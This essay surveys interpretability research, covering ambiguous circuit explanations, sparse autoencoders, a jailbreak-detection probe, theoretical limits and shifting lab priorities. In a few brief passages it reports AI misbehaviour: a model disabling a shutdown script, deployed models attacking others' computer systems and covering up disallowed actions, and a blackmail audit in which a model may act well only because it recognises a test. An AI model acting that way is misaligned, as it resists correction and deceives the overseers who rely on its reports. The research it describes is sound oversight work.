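*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this order "where-then-what". The opposite order, "what-then-where", starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that track its steps. To test a match, the researcher runs the algorithm and the network on one input, but sets one step and its matching neurons to the values they had on another input. The match is perfect if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs.

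Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations. They ask whether exactly one explanation of a given behaviour passes a given set of tests.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of six neurons

They chose networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. (The warehouse model that flags items for inspection follows the same rule.)

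For the first search order, the researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether it still computed XOR without error. Eighty-five circuits passed. The researchers then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

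Another network of the same size shows how so many can arise. In one of its circuits, two first-layer neurons behave alike, activating less as more inputs are 1. To read such a neuron as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and count every activation above it as 1.

| Inputs that are 1 | Activation | With a low cut-off ("not both") | With a high cut-off ("neither") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 1 | 1 |
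| One | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Low | 0 | 0 |

Exactly one input is 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the explanation needs one neuron that computes each. With cut-offs of −0.003 for the first neuron and 0.693 for the second, the first computes "not both" and the second computes "neither". With cut-offs of 0.321 and 0.230, the first computes "neither" and the second computes "not both". Both readings agree with every activation and lead to the right output. Including the choices about the later neurons, this circuit has 24 readings in total.

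The second search order also failed to find a single explanation. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons in the first network that tracked the intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the two layers from two neurons each to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 with the first search order and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network must have either none or at least that many.

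Some of these explanations differ only trivially, since two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection. But we can't determine which neuron computes "not both" by preferring the smallest circuit, because the two readings use the same neurons and connections. The conflict arises from turning three levels of activation into a yes or a no. It disappears if we instead say that each neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1, which is true of both.

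This limit applies to methods that accept any explanation that passes these tests. It is not a limit of supervised learning, because the trained network determines every number in the dispute. Stricter tests might rule out more explanations.

### Many circuits in one language model

Similar results have since come from language models, so they are not limited to tiny networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2, a model from 2019, on sentences like the one about the keys. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each gave the right name every time when run alone. Twenty searches of this kind produced circuits that were right 99.6% of the time on average and had just 11 connections in common.

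They also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a network must contain several faithful circuits with little overlap. A large network has so many combinations of connections that different combinations will add up to almost the same result.

Chen and colleagues go further and say that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their evidence for this is weaker, because a search over some 32,500 connections might assemble a working circuit that the whole model doesn't use. Some connections also matter more than others. Deleting any one of three particular connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two cut it to about 31%.

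Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, some using common tokens and others rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

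Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that circuits are generally interchangeable. Mahale again used GPT-2 and the name task, and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch components off and how to score the result, taking every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file about a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late ones. By Mahale's measure, agreement in what the circuits did was little higher than chance.

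Much of the 73.2% comes from differences in circuit size. When the circuits are the same size and the statement leaves size out, the figure is 27.1%. Neither result refutes the other, since Mahale and Makou's group used different models, tasks and tests. A company that files a circuit as evidence would still have to show that another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion.

Mechanisms can also differ between models, so a circuit found in one may not support a claim about language models in general. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), models of about a billion parameters from different families achieve the same ability through different mechanisms.

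### Twelve neurons and *The Lion King*

Many demonstrations use a group of neurons instead of a full circuit. The interpretability company Goodfire gave a language model a riddle whose answer was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. After the researchers removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and gave "Scar" a probability of 24%. Removing 18 random neurons left that probability at 91%.

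*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) asks how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, and Yavuz did so in small models from three families, using two-step questions. For example, in a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the first step gives France and the second gives Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the country. In this example, a switch means the model then preferred "France" to "Paris".

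| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons switched the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that switched it (median) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Size of the smallest subset that switched it (range) | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Switched questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

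Twelve random neurons never switched an answer. The selected neurons had a similar effect when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much less on other questions.

The neurons' effects roughly added up, which helps to explain the last row. Suppose six neurons each lower a model's preference for the right answer by one point. If the preference starts at 2.5 points, any three neurons can reverse it, and so can the other three. If it starts at 4.5 points, reversing it takes five of the six, so any two sets that work must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets worked on 13 of the 15 switched questions where the model's preference was weak, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. A group of neurons can therefore look unique because the model was confident. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the data.

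In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting a group of 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions, so the group passed the usual checks. Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, and the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to be on, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other particular city.

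When Yavuz applied a similar control to the two-step questions, activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably. So part of the switch to "France" may come from disrupting "Paris" rather than from any information about France in the neurons.

The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and it changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. Each question had only one random group for comparison. Yavuz looked for the smallest subsets only among 12 neurons already selected, largely for their individual strength, and a different selection could have contained more or fewer alternatives. Yavuz did not test the 18 neurons in Goodfire's demonstration, so the results don't refute it.

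### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis involved so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents a similar experiment with a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this to some extent. The paper lists comparable results for feature attribution, circuit discovery and several other methods.

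A correction for multiple comparisons removes the chance correlations, but a classifier may still detect "wonderful" in a random network's activations, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. The classifier's success is then real, but it isn't evidence that training taught the network about sentiment.

As a remedy, the paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. They should then report their uncertainty and test the result against a specific alternative, such as the same network with random weights. This test can take little computation. If a finding is stronger in the trained network than in each of 20 random versions, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in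 21, or just under 5%.

The alternative that an explanation is compared with has to match the claim. Comparing Yavuz's capital-city neurons with random neurons supports the claim that they affect the answer, because their effect is much larger. The claim that they represent Paris needs a comparison between their activations on questions about Paris and on questions about other cities.

Better statistics won't produce a unique explanation if several are equally good. The paper attributes much of the trouble with circuits to overdetermination, where each of several pathways is enough to produce the behaviour. In a room with two lamps, switching off either one leaves the room lit, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Repeating these two tests doesn't help, but switching off both lamps at once shows that the light depends on the pair. Researchers can likewise try more complex combinations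 of interventions on a network. If several explanations still fit the results, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of only the one the method found.

### Which purposes need a single explanation

Someone who only wants to steer a model towards "France" can use any subset of neurons that works. Predicting the model's behaviour doesn't require a unique circuit either, but two circuits that give the same output on every tested input may differ on a new one. Anyone who relies on a circuit for prediction should therefore test it on the kinds of input that matter to them.

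Removing a behaviour is harder because another circuit may take over when a developer deletes one. Researchers have seen later parts of a network compensate for a deleted attention head. The developer needs to find every alternative that could replace the deleted circuit, but doesn't need the circuit to be unique.

The existence of a second, equally good explanation matters most for claims about the mechanism itself. If a scientist claims that a network's first neuron computes "not both", and an equally good explanation assigns that job to the second neuron, the evidence doesn't support the claim. The same is true of a regulatory filing that locates a behaviour in the early layers, if an equally good explanation locates it elsewhere.

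*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether researchers should expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the single correct level. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, the best description depends on the aim, and researchers should judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

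Pluralism explains why a circuit of attention heads and a circuit of neurons can both be useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in models of up to four billion parameters, circuits made of whole components were more consistent across examples than circuits of neurons, but less specific to the task. Which kind is better depends on whether someone wants a stable description or one that distinguishes between tasks.

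But Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply and looked for explanations with the same aim and the same level of detail. The two readings of the XOR neurons contradict each other, even if we call them different perspectives. A pluralist can answer that both are useful simplifications of an activation with three levels. That is a good answer, but the pluralist then has to give up the claim to have discovered *the* algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that identifiability matters even more to someone who believes a network has one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out.

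### Training models to be interpretable

Developers can also train a model in a way that allows fewer competing explanations. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks involving Python code, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

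One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the researchers are confident that they understand all of it. The circuits studied were sufficient for their tasks when everything else in the model was frozen at its average activation, and deleting them badly damaged performance. The damage from deletion makes it unlikely that the model had a completely separate circuit that could do the same job, but it doesn't rule out different interpretations of the same nodes.

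Another circuit led to a testable prediction. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. But later work suggests that the method makes more than a few circuits readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

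Guide Labs took a less resource-intensive approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, by inserting a layer of concepts just before the output (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). The model calculates each token's score by adding contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts learned during training, and a remainder. The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Because the score is exactly this sum, there is only one correct answer to how much each concept contributed for a given model and output. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept directly.

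The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters. In tests across a thousandfold range of computing power, it reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow as models got larger. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because the other models had more training, that gap doesn't cleanly measure how much interpretability reduces performance.

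Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee isn't "total mechanistic transparency". A label can be incomplete, as when a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. If the developers retrain the model, the list of labelled concepts stays the same, but the new model may rely on different concepts for the same answer. Most of Steerling-8B is a large transformer that works out how strongly each concept applies, and the design doesn't prevent that part from containing as many competing circuits as GPT-2.

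## Asking for a complete account of a large language model

A circuit accounts for one behaviour at most. Some researchers have wanted an account of everything a language model does.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. They began with models of at most two layers, which had attention heads but no MLP blocks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has likened the goal to a very accurate MRI scan that would reveal all of a model's inner workings.

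Many people wanted a complete account of a model so that they could be sure it had no dangerous behaviour. One plan, known as enumerative safety, was to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. Finding a single fault doesn't require a complete account, but ruling out all faults does, because a dangerous behaviour could be in any part the developer skipped.

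A large language model's code and weights are already a complete and perfectly faithful account of it, since they reproduce every output. But eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill 16 gigabytes. The hard part is producing an account that people can also read.

### A dictionary for activations

Researchers first tried to read networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recounts the best-known example, a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

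Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the main tool for separating these combinations. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. If **x** is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE calculates

**f** = ReLU(W**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = D**f** + **c**

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in **f** is called a latent, and there are usually many more latents than activations. Each column of D is a dictionary entry, the pattern of activations that goes with one latent. Training adjusts W, D, **b** and **c** to make the reconstruction **x̂** close to **x** while keeping most latents at zero. Researchers then label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. They don't have to specify concepts before training the SAE, so they may find some they didn't expect.

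Suppose a model has only two activations and the SAE's dictionary has three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) can be reconstructed perfectly as three units of the first entry plus four of the second, or as five units of the third alone. Sparsity favors the third entry because it uses one entry instead of two. If the model had combined the concepts that the first two entries represent, that explanation would be wrong. Sparsity is an assumption about how models work, and the activations alone don't confirm it.

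Real SAEs also leave something out. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An SAE with errors this large might still find interesting concepts, but it can't support a claim to have listed them all.

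### DeepMind's negative results

By 2025, researchers had put a great deal of work into SAEs but had no good way to tell whether the work was succeeding, because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the results with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step towards understanding models, SAEs should already make something possible that simpler methods did not.

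The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, a chat model with nine billion parameters. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. Others contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as a request to count the words in the text. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the detectors hadn't encountered.

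The simple method was a linear probe, a linear model trained on the activations from labelled prompts. Its AUC was a perfect 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones.

The alternative, a detector that used only a few SAE latents, coped worse with new jailbreaks than the linear probe did. The team had expected it to cope better, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less room to learn accidental patterns. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents together did well on the training prompts and similar ones, but distinctly worse on the new kinds. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

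Another test shows that the SAEs had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUC about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar kinds of prompt. On new kinds, its AUC was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAEs that had extra training.

SAEs did help the team clean their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and it turned out that only the harmless prompts included questions. A linear probe would presumably have learned the same accidental clue without anyone noticing. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also reveal such clues.

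Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the main experiment didn't test whether SAEs give a complete list of concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe if harmful intent, as the people who labelled the prompts understood it, isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that an SAE with a complete and crisp list should have done better, and that the experiment was only one of several disappointments. He added that attempts to use SAEs to make models forget things had also gone badly, and that the few successes seemed contrived.

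Marks's objection is logically sound. As another commenter suggested, a fairer test of the model's own concepts might be to use them to predict its behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. But the objection doesn't help anyone who hoped to use SAEs for assurance. If people can't use a list of a model's concepts to recognise harmful intent in a prompt, it's hard to see how they could use it to confirm that the model has no harmful intent.

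These results show a gap in current tools. Smith and colleagues write that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems with SAEs from fixable ones.

### A short account cannot be a complete one

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that if an AI system performs well in a sufficiently complex environment, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful, though an explanation can easily have either property alone. This mathematical result applies to every tool, including those nobody has invented.

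The paper calls an explanation completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any desired precision. It doesn't define "interpretable" and assumes only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, because people can read and remember only so much.

The measure of performance is perplexity. If a model gives the correct answer *y* to a prompt *x* with probability Q(*y*|*x*), its perplexity is 1/Q(*y*|*x*). A model that gives the correct answer with probability 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, which is 3 bits when expressed as a logarithm to base 2. A model that is certain of the correct answer scores 0 bits, so lower is better.

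Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity. C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints *y* when given *x*. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

For binary programs, the theorem is

−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + B + 2 log₂(B + 1) ≥ C(*y*|*x*) + *k*

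where B is the length of the explanation in bits and *k* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. In words, the model's log perplexity and the length of its explanation can't add up to much less than the complexity of the answer. The same inequality holds for averages over many prompts and answers.

The reason is that a completely faithful explanation can be turned into a program that prints the answer, *y*. The explanation gives the probability of every output. Given those probabilities, picking out an answer with a probability of one in eight takes about three more bits, and a less likely answer takes more. The explanation, these extra bits, and a little more to mark where the explanation ends make up a program for *y*. Apart from the constant, their total length can't be less than C(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints *y* given *x*.

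For example, suppose an answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs at least 7,974 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each.

### What the theorem leaves open

An explanation of 1,140 characters would fit on half a page, so its length isn't much of an obstacle. For any one prompt, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. A program can always print an answer by containing it, so the answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length.

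A complete explanation has to be longer when the answers are long and full of unrelated facts. Imagine a telephone enquiries program that can give the numbers of a million people, each a random string of seven digits. A complete explanation of its answer to one caller's question can be as short as "asked about this person, it always replies 555 0142". But someone could also ask for all million numbers at once. That answer has a complexity of about 23 million bits, and the program always gets it right, so a complete explanation of the program has to contain the whole directory, which takes at least 3.3 million characters.

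A language model that has learned millions of unrelated facts is in much the same position. Any account that reproduces all of its answers has to include those facts, whatever method produces it. Suzuki and Wang accept that they can't measure how complex language is. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Their evidence that language is complex is that nobody generated good text with a short program before large models. This makes the premise plausible, but it's a hypothesis and not part of the proof.

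The complexity must also come from something the model has learned. If the correct answers were coin tosses, even the best possible model would have a log perplexity about as high as the complexity of those answers. An explanation of that model could be as short as "it tosses a fair coin".

The directory is also a reason to doubt that a very long explanation is useless. Suzuki and Wang argue that a long explanation with a regular pattern could be replaced by a short one, so the theorem also rules it out. A telephone directory has no such pattern, and at 3,000 characters a page it would run to about 1,100 pages. Yet people used directories for a century without memorising them, because each entry makes sense by itself and the entries are in alphabetical order. An account of a language model could be enormous and still be useful if people, or programs working for them, could find and check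 the relevant part. Nobody has shown that such an account exists for a real model, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

It also doesn't exclude partial explanations, which Suzuki and Wang recommend. They advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use, and governments to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. Assurance may need only a partial explanation. The short sentence "The program never gives out an unlisted number" could be true for every possible question, even though it describes almost nothing else about the program's answers. Finding out whether it's true is difficult.

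### Explanations that exist but cost too much to find

The theorem rules out some explanations. In other cases, a short and completely faithful explanation exists, but finding it could take longer than the age of the universe.

Neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so any formula built from these can be written as a neural network of about the same size. Suppose such a network has 300 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 when the formula is true. If the formula is never true, "it always outputs 0" explains the network perfectly. But being sure of this requires showing that none of the 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs makes the formula true, and there are more such inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

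This is the satisfiability problem, one of the best-studied problems in computer science. Good software solves it for many formulas with far more than 300 inputs, but no known method is fast for every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Problems at least as hard as this one are called NP-hard.

If an output of 1 stands for dangerous behaviour, a developer seeking assurance has to answer this question. Anyone who finds a dangerous input can prove it by running the network once, but there may be no comparably quick way to convince others that no such input exists.

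Finding the smallest circuit is hard for the same reason. If a network always outputs 0, an empty circuit, with every part switched off, reproduces its behaviour. A method that always found the smallest circuit faithful on every input would therefore reveal whether the formula a network computes can ever be true, so the task is NP-hard. Testing circuits on a fixed list of inputs makes each test quick, but leaves too many circuits to test. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, so the number of possible circuits has 9,784 digits. Automated methods such as ACDC avoid searching them all, but can miss the smallest one.

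A smaller task is to explain a single prediction by finding the fewest input features that guarantee it. This is easy in a linear model, where you fix the features that could change the score most and stop when the rest can't reverse the decision. In a decision tree, you can easily check whether a given set of features is enough by following every branch that is still open, but finding the smallest set is NP-hard. In a neural network, even checking one set can be as hard as satisfiability. Lipton's test is to look for the same defect in a readable model. Finding the smallest set is hard even in a decision tree, which people can read, so opacity isn't the whole cause of the difficulty.

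These hardness results concern the worst case. Training isn't designed to produce networks that encode difficult logical puzzles, and a real model may have structure that makes the search much easier. Researchers can also settle for a small circuit rather than the smallest, or for a guarantee about a limited set of inputs. The results are a reason not to expect a general method that always works, but they don't show that any particular language model can't be explained.

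### Two laboratories change their aims

On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends that researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that shows whether the research is making progress on that problem. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

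The team's reasons came largely from its experience with SAEs, which had taken up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. The scores improved, and a perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could tell how useful an imperfect one was. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. The team learned more from practical tasks, where SAEs were good at making unexpected discoveries but usually did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

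In one of the team's examples, a model was solving a series of math problems on a computer. The researchers told it that the computer would shut it down when it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

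Anthropic's interpretability team, which had promoted the original goal more than any other team, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of detail (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

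Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. Anthropic's models have misbehaved in real use, for example by attacking other people's computer systems and by trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Someone has to find out why, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the method that worked in the shutdown example may become less reliable. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving practical.

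Neither laboratory bases its decision on a proof. DeepMind's team changed course before Suzuki and Wang's paper appeared, and says it can't rule out success for more ambitious goals given enough time and investment. Its case rests on failed attempts and on the belief that powerful AI may arrive soon. Anthropic's case rests more on urgency. These are good reasons to move staff between projects, but a developer can't cite them as evidence that a full account is impossible. They would be much weaker if AI development slowed down or someone found a better tool.

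Marks also has an argument that doesn't depend on deadlines. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be worth much more than a vague and approximate kind, and infers that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already. This seems right for investigating a fault, where a rough clue can lead to a decisive experiment. It is less convincing for assurance, because a rough account of a model may reveal some of its faults, but finding none in that account isn't enough reason to trust the model.

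### The case for pressing on

Some researchers still want the complete account. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that the field is far from dead, and that understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on inside it. Gao points to circuits that are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful, including those from models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights at zero. The Alignment Research Center is also still looking for mechanistic explanations that could help detect and correct misaligned models. Its returning executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

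The most encouraging new evidence comes from researchers returning to single neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped discover the circuit that made superposition famous, now thinks the field misread it. In preliminary checks of a language model with 32 billion parameters, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay presenting these results a working hypothesis.

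*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar claim on another model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons did. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

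If these results hold up, some of the trouble with SAEs came from trying to separate things that were already mostly separate. The results also make a long account that people read in parts look more realistic than it did in 2025. However, a list of each neuron's function does not yet explain how millions of neurons work together, and there may be several equally good accounts of that, as the previous section described for circuits.

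Average scores are also weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million. An account that is wrong only about that prompt will score almost 100%. The blogger testingthewaters recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer models because models can behave in new and harmful ways in situations nobody expected. Ordinary text contains few such situations. testingthewaters also notes that nobody knows whether the new techniques work on the leading companies' private models.

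### Whether science should name its use first

A commenter called Richard raised a more general objection to Nanda and colleagues' post. He argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that it's nearly impossible to say in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would benefit the world, especially before working out the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years, they might have worked on something else. Richard worries that a whole generation of safety researchers is choosing small, defensible projects and no longer trying to solve the central problem.

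Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small steps, so anyone who thinks small steps could be enough should generally prefer them. A third pointed out that curiosity was also a main driver of AI research, and so helped to create the danger. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the results make anything possible. A researcher may continue after that, but should decide to do so deliberately.

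Newton and Darwin are a biased sample because we remember the curious people who succeeded. To know whether curiosity is a good strategy, we would also need to count the curious people who spent their lives on theories that led nowhere. But two weeks is very short for a science that may need new concepts. Nanda and colleagues say that Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which they consider unusually successful at exploratory work, tends to follow its curiosity and bring in measurable tasks mainly at the end.

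*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, that measuring progress by tasks drives out understanding. Interpretability methods take many resources, and the pragmatic approach compares them with methods that take few and don't examine the model's internals. Methods survive if they do better in this comparison, whether or not they have taught anyone anything. The essay urges researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving task scores.

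In DeepMind's own experiment, the linear probe won by a wide margin and detects harmful intent almost perfectly, but it reveals very little about how Gemma represents harm or what the model does with that information. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier. These limits don't matter for blocking harmful prompts, but they mean the probe's success is hardly progress toward understanding the model.

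Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding directly. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers had to discover it. A task can also be as simple as making a prediction that could turn out to be false. They acknowledge the risk of optimising for the wrong thing, and give the example of a lie detector that scores well because it catches models that write "I should lie now", but misses those that deceive more carefully.

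This reply removes much of the disagreement. Newton couldn't have named the uses of mechanics, but he could predict where a planet would be. We can likewise ask curious researchers for predictions that might fail without asking them to promise a product. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a similar middle position, agreeing that research needs grounding in a model's behaviour but also seeing some value in the ambitious goal.

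The remaining dispute is over how long to fund work that makes good predictions but has no use yet, and neither side has evidence that would settle it. A scientist can reasonably study a network without saying what decision the results will support. But a company that wants to release a model on the grounds that its researchers understand it has to name the dangerous behaviour it claims to have ruled out, and show that their account covers the inputs that could trigger that behaviour.

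## Reading a language model's unspoken reasoning during a safety audit

Before Anthropic releases a model, its staff test the model in simulated situations where it could do something dangerous. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The auditors check whether it tries to blackmail him. If it behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is poor evidence of how it would treat a real engineer.

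Models sometimes write down such suspicions, but the loan experiments showed that a model's stated reasons can leave out things that affected its decision. Auditors therefore want an explanation of what the model represented but didn't mention. The explanation should help them decide how much weight to give a test result and where to look for the cause of bad behaviour, so it has to be faithful even when the model wrote nothing on the subject.

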